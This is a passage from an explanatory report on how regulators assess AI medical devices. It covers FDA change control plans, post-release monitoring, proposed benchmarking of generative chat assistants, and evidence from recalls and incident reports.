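The differences are small enough to be chance, as the study acknowledges, but the company did not have to prove an improvement. The plan required version 2 to meet the original device's endpoints (sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%) and to be no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1, allowing for statistical uncertainty. Version 2 met all of these requirements.

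A ten-point margin is wide for a test with a sensitivity of 41%. A version that found four fewer patients than version 1 could have stayed within it, but would probably have failed the other criterion, because 30 patients out of 83 is too few to show convincingly that sensitivity is above 30%. A plan with both a fixed minimum and a comparison is harder to pass by accident than a plan with only one.

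The subgroup evidence is weaker. The protocol required the company to check that the new version was no worse than the old one in subgroups, but Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe their subgroup comparisons as exploratory and unable to support claims about any particular group. Only eight of the patients who needed the fallback had the disease. Among patients with well-preserved lung function, each version found 11.8% of cases, so the new inputs did not improve detection of mild disease, which is the hardest to see.

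The 300 scans came from registries and trials that collected patients between 2005 and 2018. Testing on them was a fair way to compare the two versions, but it could not show how either performs on the scanners and patients of 2026. The study, which IMVARIA staff co-wrote, lists the reuse of the cohort as a limitation but justifies the method as far more efficient than a new clinical study for each revision. The method is more efficient, and a firm might never release an improvement this small if it had to run a new clinical study first.

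### Can monitoring catch a bad update?

A firm can partly make up for a weak test by watching the device after release. FDA expects manufacturers that have a change control plan to monitor safety and performance as they make changes. It asks what would trigger retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data or a drift in the data, and whether the firm has criteria for returning devices to an earlier version. How to do this well is less settled. The law firm Sterne Kessler notes that FDA took public comments until 1 December 2025 on real-world evaluation, including monitoring triggers and responses to them.

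The easiest signal to monitor is the share of X-rays that the model flags, because it requires no labels. However, it would not reveal the problem with portable machines. Because collapsed lungs are rare and most flags are false alarms, the share flagged in the hospital with many portable images would fall only from about 6.7% to 6.6%.

The firm would do better to compare the flags with radiologists' final reports. Suppose this hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year, 200 of which show a collapsed lung. About 120 of those 200 would be portable images, or 30 every three months. If sensitivity on portable images fell from 90% to 75%, the model would miss seven or eight of the 30 instead of three. The plan could require the hospital to return to the previous version if the model misses seven or more in any three-month batch. This rule would have about a 65% chance of catching the drop in a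 given batch, and about a 3% chance of a false alarm if sensitivity were still 90%. Pooling data from several hospitals would reveal the drop sooner. The comparison would still overlook patients whom both the model and the radiologist missed.

The firm can easily go back to an old version of the model because it has kept the parameter file, but this helps only if the update caused the problem. If a new scanner caused it, the old version may fail too, and the firm may have to retrain the model or tell the hospital to stop using it with that scanner.

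### How many devices have a plan?

Almarie and colleagues read the public summaries of all 168 devices with machine learning that FDA authorised in 2024 and found a change control plan for 28 (16.7%). Of the 125 radiology devices, 15 had one. They attribute the low figure to manufacturers' uncertainty about what FDA expects. A simpler explanation is that the final guidance appeared only in December of that year, so the count is a poor guide to uptake today.

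Hospitals can learn less from the summaries than they might want. FDA recommends that public documents describe the planned changes, the test methods and the performance a change must achieve, though they can leave out trade secrets. Almarie and colleagues recorded whether a plan existed, but not how much of the plan was public. Only 49 of the 168 summaries gave both the device's sensitivity and its specificity, and 26 gave patients' race or ethnicity. A hospital will struggle to judge a plan for changing a device if it can't find out how the current version performs.

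A change control plan often reuses the tests behind the original authorisation, so the quality of those tests matters too. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract information from 1,227 FDA summaries. The share describing a prospective study, which collects its cases after the study begins, stayed at around 10% from 1995 to 2025. The share mentioning tests at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%, which is more encouraging for models that must work in new hospitals.

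Other countries may follow the American approach. On 6 August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). It has the same three parts as FDA's guidance and covers all medical software, as the insurer Medmarc points out in *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Under its principles, a plan should be limited to specific changes within the original intended use, and based on risk and evidence. Firms should be open with users and manage the plan throughout the product's life.

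IMDRF asks for acceptance criteria that are quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. A lower bound of 85% on all 300 cases is quantitative and statistically sound, but a reviewer could argue that it is not clinically meaningful if it lets the model get much worse for the sickest patients. IMDRF also asks firms to monitor the cumulative effect of their changes. Its document creates no legal requirements, and some countries do not accept change control plans. A regulator that does accept them may not allow versions adapted to a single hospital, so a firm could end up maintaining different versions of its model for different markets.

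### Is a frozen model safer?

A change control plan replaces FDA's review of each change with a test that FDA reviewed once. In an ordinary submission, someone at the agency could notice the 15 out of 20 and ask about it. Under a plan, nobody outside the firm has to look at that number unless a criterion covers it. If the test has faulty labels or too few hospitals, the plan can't fix it, and the firm applies the same flawed test to every later version.

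If a firm commits to criteria before it knows the results, it cannot decide afterwards that a disappointing figure was unimportant. Later review offers less protection, because a reviewer who sees only the finished submission may never learn which other measures the firm considered.

Without a plan, a model often stays the same for years. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2025) argues that validating a fixed system once is not enough for machine learning, because models evolve as they meet new data. Most authorised models do not evolve this way, and Healthcare Dive described those on the market in 2024 as "locked". But a locked model can still become less reliable as hospitals change, as happened with Epic's sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived. The surgeons' white paper *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* (2026) warns that without good plans, regulatory bottlenecks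 could delay improvements.

The running example gives an idea of how many patients such a delay could leave undiagnosed. Suppose that new scanners lower the frozen model's sensitivity by ten percentage points at all the hospitals that use it, which together see 2,000 collapsed lungs a year. The model would miss 200 more patients a year, or about 83 during a median FDA review of 151 days. If radiologists caught 70% to 90% of those, 8 to 25 more patients would go undiagnosed while a better version waited for clearance.

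A bad update can do similar damage, and staff may be less prepared for it. Users of a frozen model can learn its weaknesses and, for example, read portable images with extra care, but retraining may replace those weaknesses with unfamiliar ones. The case for a plan is therefore strongest where the firm has evidence that the current model is failing and enough recent cases to show that the new one is better, including for the patients most at risk. If the firm retrains annually with no particular problem to solve and tests on the same 300 images as before, keeping the old version may be safer.

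## How could generative devices with open-ended outputs be assessed?

The X-ray model outputs only a score between 0 and 1, which a tester can compare with a label. A generative device produces open-ended text, images or other content. Suppose the X-ray manufacturer also makes a chat assistant for people with chest symptoms. A patient describes the problem, and the assistant asks questions, then advises the patient to call an ambulance, see a doctor or wait. The assistant runs on a large language model that the firm rents from a supplier.

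Nobody can list every message the assistant might receive. One patient with a collapsed lung might write "sharp pain on the left when I breathe in", and another "a bit puffed since the gym". Many replies to each message would be acceptable, so testers have no single right answer to compare with. The same message may get different replies, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The supplier may also update the model, which would change the device without the manufacturer doing anything.

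Randomness alone makes an ordinary test ambiguous. Suppose one assistant gives each patient the right advice 90% of the time, and another is always right for 90% of patients and always wrong for the rest. With one test conversation per patient, both score about 90%. The firm could largely fix the first assistant by running the model three times and using the most urgent answer, though this would cause more false alarms. It would not help the second assistant. Only repeated tests on the same patients would tell the two apart.

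The new specification on risk management for learned models excludes generative devices. In the United States, the main official attempt to address them is FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released on 18 August 2026. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas. The agency had little experience with such devices. In September a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had not yet authorised any generative device, which seems to conflict with UpDoc's announcement about its insulin software.

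### How independently it acts, and how much harm an error could do

FDA suggests placing each function of a generative device on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four positions on it: information that directs nobody, such as a score for future heart risk; information that directs an action, such as a strong recommendation to seek emergency care; action that a clinician supervises; and fully autonomous action. The second axis is how serious the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. FDA's examples show how the second can matter as much as the first:

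| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Hydrocortisone cream for a poison ivy rash | Whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts autonomously | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

The chat assistant only gives advice, but its advice concerns chest pain, so it would rank high on the second axis. Adding "talk to your doctor" to each reply would not make the advice less directive in FDA's view. The agency would also look at whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can drift into telling the patient what to do. It counts both missed emergencies and unnecessary hospital visits as errors, so it would not consider an assistant safe just because it sent everyone to hospital.

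FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk than functions for professionals, since patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, objects to presuming this. It told FDA that how an output leads to a decision matters more than who the user is, and that a tool that gathers points to raise at a future appointment differs from one that recommends changing a medicine today. That is right, but it does not lower the chat assistant's risk, because nobody checks the advice before the patient acts on it.

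The Chamber also complains that the line between directive and non-directive information is unclear, so two manufacturers could place similar devices at different positions on the grid. It asks for worked examples, and for requirements that rise gradually so that firms do not design around a boundary. FDA has not specified how much evidence any position on the grid would require. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's analysis, adds that it is unclear how the grid relates to FDA's three existing device classes, or which generative functions count as devices.

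### An exam, then supervised practice

FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to generative devices that borrows from medical training. Medical schools cannot test students on every patient they might meet, so they rely on exams followed by supervised practice. Similarly, a manufacturer would first run benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and then confirm the results under clinical conditions. It would test the finished device, not just the general-purpose "foundation model" it is built on.

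Innolitics lists the ten elements that FDA proposes for benchmarking. The firm would choose those that fit the device's intended use and risk. The questions in the right-hand column apply the elements to the invented chat assistant.

| Group | Element | Question for the chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | Does it send a breathless patient to hospital soon enough? |
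| Safety | Staying within its role | Can a user trick it into recommending a prescription drug? Does it refuse reasonable questions? |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | Does it sound sure of advice that experts dispute? |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Does it follow current guidelines, including for pregnant patients? |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Does it ask about breathlessness before it settles on a pulled muscle? |
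| Clinical proficiency | Numbers and measurements | Does it notice an impossible oxygen reading? |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Can a frightened patient understand what to do? |
| Generalisability | Robustness and repeatability | Does the advice stay the same if the patient rewords the message? |
| Generalisability | Performance in subgroups | Does it work as well for people who write in dialect? |
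| Agentic | Planning and using tools | If it books an appointment, does it notice when the booking fails? |

The last element applies only to agentic systems, which carry out tasks of several steps.

The manufacturer would fix its methods and acceptance criteria before testing. But Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that these criteria should come from design inputs, the written requirements for the product, and that FDA does not discuss how to write design inputs for a device whose outputs vary. She thinks that question should come before any discussion of risk and testing. She also regards benchmarking and clinical confirmation as essentially verification and validation under new names.

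Her objection raises the problem of the missing specification again. The firm could again write partial specifications for the chat assistant, such as "If a patient reports sudden chest pain and breathlessness, the assistant must advise emergency care." This rule covers any number of conversations and any wording of the reply, but it does not cover a patient who says they are "a bit puffed" unless the assistant asks the right question. Requirements about what the assistant must ask would help.

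The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it implies a general, human-like ability. It would prefer that firms test a device on the specific tasks it has to perform and state where it is unreliable. FDA's ten elements already depend on intended use, so the two positions may lead to similar tests. They differ on what a firm could claim after a good score, and the Chamber's narrower claim is easier to support.

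Clinical confirmation could take five forms, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The device processes information from past patients.
2. **Shadow deployment.** It runs in a working clinic, but its outputs do not affect care.
3. **Standardised patient interactions.** Trained actors play patients.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge its outputs on real cases.
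5. **A prospective study.** Researchers follow patients as the device is used, sometimes in a randomised trial.

FDA does not expect every generative device to need a prospective study. That seems reasonable for software that summarises patient records, since testers can run it on old records and compare the results. Skipping a prospective study is more doubtful for a chat assistant. Old transcripts contain patients' answers to a nurse's questions, but the assistant would have asked different ones, and an assistant running in shadow mode cannot talk to the patient. Actors can play patients in test conversations, but an actor who has learned the case may describe the symptoms more clearly than someone in pain.

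### Who marks the answers?

Open-ended outputs have no single correct answer, so someone has to judge whether each one is good enough. FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice" (quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026). If a clinician will use the device, the comparison might instead involve the clinician and device working together.

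The adjudicators would follow scoring rules based on guidelines or checked by experts, and would be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA is also considering whether outside organisations could run parts of the assessment and keep the test data. Keeping the data private would help because, as FDA acknowledges, a language model may have seen the questions in a public benchmark during training, in which case its score would partly reflect memory.

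An adjudicator may itself be a language model, and the same expectation of independence then applies. Innolitics, which helps manufacturers prepare submissions, has been asking FDA since 2024 to accept language models as adjudicators, arguing that doctors could mark 1,000 outputs and a model trained on their marks could handle the rest. It says the adjudicator should also be qualified for the clinical subject and checked against a sample that people have marked. Its earlier proposal used an acceptance rate above 95%.

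When dangerous errors are rare, a high rate of agreement is a poor measure of the judge, just as overall accuracy was for the X-ray model. Suppose 200 of 10,000 test conversations contain dangerous advice. A judge that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would report 680 dangerous conversations, more than three times the true number. The firm could correct for this if it knew the judge's error rates, but a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain only about 20 dangerous ones. If the judge caught 19 of those, its true detection rate could be from about 76% to 99%. To narrow that range, doctors would need to mark many more dangerous examples, including some written for the purpose.

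Independence is also harder to establish for model judges than for human ones. Two companies may have trained their models on much of the same text, so a judge model with no commercial link to the device could still have learned the same errors.

### Does a good exam score predict good advice?

A passing score on a medical exam may be much weaker evidence of clinical competence for a language model than for a doctor. The exam tests only a few of the abilities a doctor needs. Doctors who pass usually have the others too, because they have spent years with patients and have the common sense that people share. A language model can have the medical knowledge without those other abilities.

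In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested how well people assess medical situations with help from a language model. They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. Each participant had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they would normally use at home.

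| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group on either measure. They often left out important details and sometimes ignored a correct suggestion. The team also tried two cheaper ways to predict these failures, a standard set of medical exam questions and conversations in which another language model played the patient, but neither worked. This is a reason to be cautious about simulated patients, although FDA's proposal involves trained actors, whom the study did not test.

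The participants were healthy people reading a script, and somebody with real chest pain might describe it better or worse. The three models are also old now. Newer ones may produce better questions and clearer advice. But greater medical knowledge alone could not have closed the gap in the first row, because the models could already produce the correct answer in 95% of cases. A manufacturer that wanted to claim its newer assistant had overcome the problem could repeat the experiment with it, which would cost far less than a clinical trial.

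*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi and colleagues, 2025) took 68 multiple-choice questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A model that reasons its way to the diagnosis should still reject the remaining options, but the accuracy of six models fell by 9 to 38 percentage points. This shows that models with similar exam scores can differ greatly once the format changes. It does not prove that models reason worse than people, because people also find such questions harder and the study had no group of doctors for comparison.

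Results may be better when the user is a clinician. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied an assistant that checked clinicians' decisions during 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. According to doctors who reviewed the records, clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The share of patients who later reported not feeling better did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI, which supplied the model, took part in the study. The clinicians could gather the facts and reject poor suggestions, the steps that went wrong for the public in the British experiment.

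Matching the average score of a panel of doctors also isn't a sufficient standard for a device used at scale. Doctors have different weaknesses, and a colleague may catch what one of them misses. A chat assistant that missed collapsed lungs in young, fit patients would repeat the mistake with every such patient who used it. A device that matched the median doctor would be better than many of the people it might replace, but the firm would still have to look for clusters of errors.

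For an assistant that talks to patients, a benchmark is mainly useful as an easy way to reject bad versions. A good score cannot replace a test with ordinary users, and FDA should require such a test wherever the advice depends on the user's own description of the problem.

### When the supplier changes the model

The chat assistant's manufacturer may pass such a test and then find that its supplier has replaced the model. FDA asks how firms should detect and evaluate these changes. According to Arnold & Porter, the options range from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. A change control plan might cover some updates, but Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that it is hard to specify in advance a change that another company will make.

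The firm could repeat its original benchmarks after every update and compare the results. Innolitics has proposed running them every night, to catch a supplier that changes the model without notice. This should reveal a large change, but the firm could easily miss a small one. If dangerous advice rose from one conversation in 1,000 to two, the average number of such conversations in a nightly test of 500 would rise only from 0.5 to 1. A safer option is a contract that requires the supplier to keep the tested version available and to give notice before withdrawing it. A firm that runs its own copy of a downloadable model avoids unannounced changes altogether.

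The manufacturer may also know little about how the supplier built the model. FDA suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File", in which the supplier would give the agency confidential information that manufacturers could refer to in their submissions. The file might include the model's design, the origin of its training data, known failures, results for different patient groups and commitments to announce updates. It would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective.

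Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this in MedTech Dive to the maker of a gel capsule, which can tell FDA what the capsule contains without telling the drug company. The comparison explains the confidentiality well, but a reviewer can infer much more from a capsule's ingredients than from a description of a model's training data, which does not show what the assistant will tell a patient with chest pain. The entries on known failures and updates would be more useful. But FDA recognises that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose", and the developer of a general-purpose model may earn most of its revenue from it outside medicine.

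### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after it

In its paper, FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors the device more closely in use. Monitoring could mean repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and checking for drift in performance.

Innolitics strongly supports the trade, which would also lower its clients' costs before their devices go on sale. It argues that a study before release tests only one version of a model in one group of patients, whereas monitoring can reveal failures nobody predicted. Lenz is sceptical that much will change. FDA has said before that later data could resolve some doubts about a device, but in her experience it has been reluctant to approve devices on that basis. She also thinks the monitoring may require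 new legal powers.

Whether the trade is safe depends on how many people use the device while evidence is being collected. Suppose the chat assistant has 100,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000. If clinicians read a random 500 each month, they have about a 39% chance of seeing at least one dangerous reply in the first month, and need six months to reach 95%. By then about 600 patients have received dangerous advice, and the firm still knows little about how common such advice is.

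Now suppose the firm limits the assistant to 1,000 conversations a month at first, and clinicians read each one the same day. After three months they have read the same 3,000 conversations, but only about three patients have received dangerous advice, and the clinicians may have been able to call them back. A regulator could therefore accept the trade on condition that the firm adds users only as evidence of safety accumulates. Without such a limit, the trade shifts the risk from the manufacturer to patients.

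FDA is already trying something similar. Its TEMPO pilot lets companies collect data from real patients while exempt from the usual requirements for authorisation before sale. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, according to MedTech Dive.

### Who would be responsible?

FDA took comments until 19 October and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, a news report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). Several groups representing hospitals and doctors wanted developers to be accountable for safety and performance because developers are best placed to evaluate their products, Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight that leaves room for innovation.

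The positions resemble those on an earlier FDA request about monitoring all kinds of AI devices. MedTech Dive reported that patients had wanted stronger reporting after release, medical groups had wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies had asked FDA to rely on its existing rules. Some patient advocates think the new proposals are too narrow. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots, even those not marketed for health. A patient with chest pain can already ask a general chatbot about it, and none of FDA's tests would apply to the chatbot.

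Some experts also question FDA's legal authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. In the United States, states license doctors and FDA regulates products, and an assessment modelled on licensing blurs that division.

Firm rules may not come soon. At a conference in Boston in October, US and UK regulators discussed their continuing work on frameworks better suited to generative products, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Covington notes that FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance years later. Until firm rules exist, FDA's decisions on individual devices may set the practical standard, as they did with early change control plans.

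Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but that in her experience this is "not always happening". Large academic hospitals check AI tools themselves, but a chat assistant that people use at home may have no hospital checking it. If the assistant tells someone to wait and that person later arrives at an emergency department with a collapsed lung, the manufacturer has the conversation and the emergency department has the diagnosis. Effective monitoring would require somebody to link the two.

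## Does following the process make devices safer in practice?

There is little evidence on whether medical devices made under IEC 62304 harm fewer patients, and there is even less for devices that use learned models than for those with ordinary software. Regulators were already collecting reports of device failures when the standard was published in 2006, and those reports could in principle be used to make the comparison.

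### Evidence about the process or about the product

The best-known criticism of process-based assurance predates most devices with learned models. In the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US expert committee argued that developers of critical software should present direct evidence that the system does what people depend on it to do. In *A direct path to dependable software* (2010), the committee's chair, Daniel Jackson, calls the usual process-based approach indirect because it infers that a product is dependable from how closely its developers followed trusted practices.

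The committee proposed a "dependability case", which is closely related to the safety case. For the infusion pump, the evidence would be the tests and a reading of the comparison function. As a rule of thumb, reviewing a case should cost at most a tenth as much as building it, so that outsiders can afford to check it.

The committee still wanted firms to follow good practice. It considered testing alone usually insufficient, expected developers to combine it with analysis, and wrote that a case would "inevitably involve appeals to the process". For example, a version record can show that a hospital received the version of the pump's software that passed a test, which the test itself cannot show. The National Research Council recommended controlling versions carefully and rerunning old tests automatically, but warned that such practices were "no silver bullet".

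Following the process also has benefits that a database of failures cannot show. If a reviewer notices that nobody specified what a drug pump should do when a dose limit is missing, the overdose this could have caused never happens, so there is nothing to report. After a failure, a firm with good records can find the hospitals that have the faulty version, trace the fault to a requirement or a change, and look for the same mistake in its other products.

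The two kinds of evidence are therefore compatible, and the dispute is about how much a regulator may conclude from the process alone. The committee's alternative, direct evidence, is also weaker for a learned model than it was for the pump. Much of the analysis the committee had in mind depends on people being able to reason about the code, so the direct evidence for the X-ray model would be mostly test results.

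FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) contains one of the few counts relevant to this dispute. Of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998, FDA attributed 242 (7.7%) to software failures. In 192 of those cases (79%), the defect came from a change the firm made after the product's first release. FDA used the figures to argue for validation and good software engineering.

The count is a good reason to take maintenance seriously, but it is weak evidence that change control works. FDA did not say how many firms had controlled their changes well, or how many changes they had made. If a typical product had one original version and four later ones, and all five were equally likely to cause a recall, 80% of recalls would come from changes. FDA began to require controls on device design in 1997, near the end of the period, but did not break the count down by year, so readers cannot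 compare recalls before and after the requirement.

### Recalls of devices with learned models

FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The number is approximate because FDA has said that the list is not meant to be exhaustive, and Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, doubted whether some of the devices on it belonged there. Most countries provide less information, since their databases usually do not mark which devices use AI.

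Several teams have matched earlier versions of this list to FDA's recall records. A recall can be either a correction or a removal, so a software fix may count as a recall even if the device never leaves the hospital. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that firms had recalled 60 of 950 devices (6.3%). These 60 devices accounted for 182 recalls because the team counted each pairing of a device with a recall number.

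About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Many devices on the list were new, which by itself would make early recalls look common, but the pattern remained when the team allowed for short follow-up. They estimated that 3.4% of devices were recalled within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. Problems that appear so soon were probably there when FDA cleared the device.

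A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that FDA could not confirm the study's numbers. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study by a different team, found broadly similar results. It counted 43 recalled devices among 903 (4.8%), with a median of 458 days from authorisation to recall.

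### Does testing on patients prevent recalls?

Lee and colleagues also reported that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) for devices without clinical validation, meaning a test on patients or on data from past patients. If testing caused the difference, this would favour evidence about the product over evidence about the process, since firms in both groups may have followed IEC 62304.

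There is another possible explanation. Some entries on FDA's list are programs, while others are whole scanners with a learned model inside, and a scanner has many more parts that can go wrong. Its manufacturer may also be less likely to report a clinical study of the model. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance, but not for this. Ren and colleagues recorded both features:

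| Devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information about a study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Before adjustment, devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be on the recall list. Ren and colleagues then adjusted for hardware and other features and estimated the risk for one typical kind of device. Its estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study (range 1.2% to 12.7%) and 4.9% without one (range 1.6% to 16.8%). These ranges are wide, so the data are compatible with no difference.

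The adjusted figures may understate the effect because the team used a method that pulls weak associations towards zero. The team also adjusted for reported problems with each device, even though poor testing could have caused those problems. A link between clinical testing and fewer recalls is plausible, but its size is uncertain, and neither study measured how well firms had followed a process standard.

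### Was the fault in the code or in the model?

Process standards should help most with ordinary code, so if most recalls came from ordinary code, that would suggest that firms had not followed the standards well enough or that the standards catch less than their supporters hope. If most recalls came instead from wrong outputs by learned models, that would suggest a gap in the standards.

Lee and colleagues put 109 of the 182 recalls (60%) under "diagnostic or measurement errors". That doesn't show that models caused most of the recalls, because such an error can start in many places, including code that attaches a correct result to the wrong patient.

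*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) uses the root causes in FDA's records. Of 162 recalls, 68 (42%) were attributed to "software design", and the firm was still investigating the cause of another 37 (23%). FDA has no root-cause category for learned models, so a network that misses sick patients and a program that rounds a dose wrongly could both count as software design.

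Changes of all kinds accounted for only 11 recalls (7%). This figure is not comparable to the 79% that FDA found for software in the 1990s, because a firm that chooses "software design" does not have to say whether the faulty design was in the first version or came in an update.

In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lin, Jain and colleagues found 113 recalls of 40 devices, attributed three quarters of the recalls to software, and gave an example for each device. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of some of their examples.

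| Reason for the recall | Likely source |
|---|---|
| The software may open another patient's scan during a comparison | Ordinary code |
| Images may appear flipped | Ordinary code |
| The software calculates the radiation dose per minute wrongly | Ordinary code |
| Weak chemical reagents cause false negatives | Neither code nor model |
| Incorrect measurements | Could be either |
| Low sensitivity delays diagnosis and treatment | Possibly the model |
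| The firm documented its quality procedures insufficiently | The process itself |

Of the 40 examples, only the one about low sensitivity clearly resembles the X-ray model missing a collapsed lung, and even that could have a different cause. Most of the software examples describe behaviour that somebody could have specified and tested. This is weak evidence that ordinary code causes most recalls of these devices, but it is not evidence that the models rarely fail. A firm is much more likely to recall a device that shows the wrong patient's scan than one that misses 8% of cases, the rate its test predicted.

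### What incident reports contain

FDA also keeps an incident database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have contributed to, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Patients and doctors may report too. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 linked to a set of 823 devices. About 91% of the reports described malfunctions.

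Two types of product, those that identify microbes and those that measure blood glucose at home, accounted for 594 of the 943 reports (63%). Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of reports, but by the counts in their table the share is at most 82%. By either figure, most devices had few reports or none. The location of the event was missing from every report, and the date was missing from about a third.

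Even the basic categories can be misleading. The database recorded two deaths, but according to the reports, the device caused neither. In another case, a patient had a negative result from software that assesses blood flow in the heart, then later developed serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The report classed this as an injury, but the manufacturer then found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake.

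Researchers can separate some causes by reading the reports' written descriptions. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2024) reviewed 429 reports this way. It classed 108 (25%) as possibly related to AI, and another 148 (34%) contained too little information to decide.

Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes some of the cases from an earlier analysis of 266 reports. In that analysis, about four in five events involved the data going into the device, such as a scan that stopped halfway, and 25 involved errors in how an algorithm processed the data. One mammography device accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, so the proportions are weak evidence about learned models in general. User mistakes caused only 18 events, but 10 of those harmed a patient, compared with 33 of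 the other 248.

Readers can therefore attribute a failure to the code or the model when a report describes it well enough, but they can't do this for the record as a whole. To find out whether the X-ray software missed a patient because of its learned parameters or because ordinary code had cropped the image, an investigator would need the original image, the exact software version and its logs. Public reports rarely include any of these.

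### Missed diagnoses that nobody reports

With the figures assumed earlier, the X-ray device would miss 160 collapsed lungs a year in 100,000 images. Babic and colleagues found 943 reports for all 823 devices, or about 67 a year. Real devices differ from this hypothetical one, but any widely used diagnostic model will miss some patients, and very few of those misses can be reaching the database.

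Software misses can go unreported for ordinary reasons. If the software misses a collapsed lung but the radiologist catches it, there is no injury to report. If the radiologist misses it too, the hospital may never find out, or may blame the radiologist. A miss within the software's promised error rate is also hard to call a malfunction.

Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates a patient has an 80% chance of a disease. If the patient turns out not to have it, the estimate may still be right, because one in five such patients should not have it. But if the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are too high. Finding this error requires comparing estimates with outcomes across many patients, as the Michigan team did with Epic's first sepsis model, because a report about one patient can't show it.

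A device can also contribute to harm while working as its maker intended. In some of the cases that Macquarie University describes, people having a heart attack used a home heart monitor that showed a normal rhythm. The monitor was not designed to detect heart attacks, and its reading may have been correct, but some of these people delayed seeking help because of the reading.

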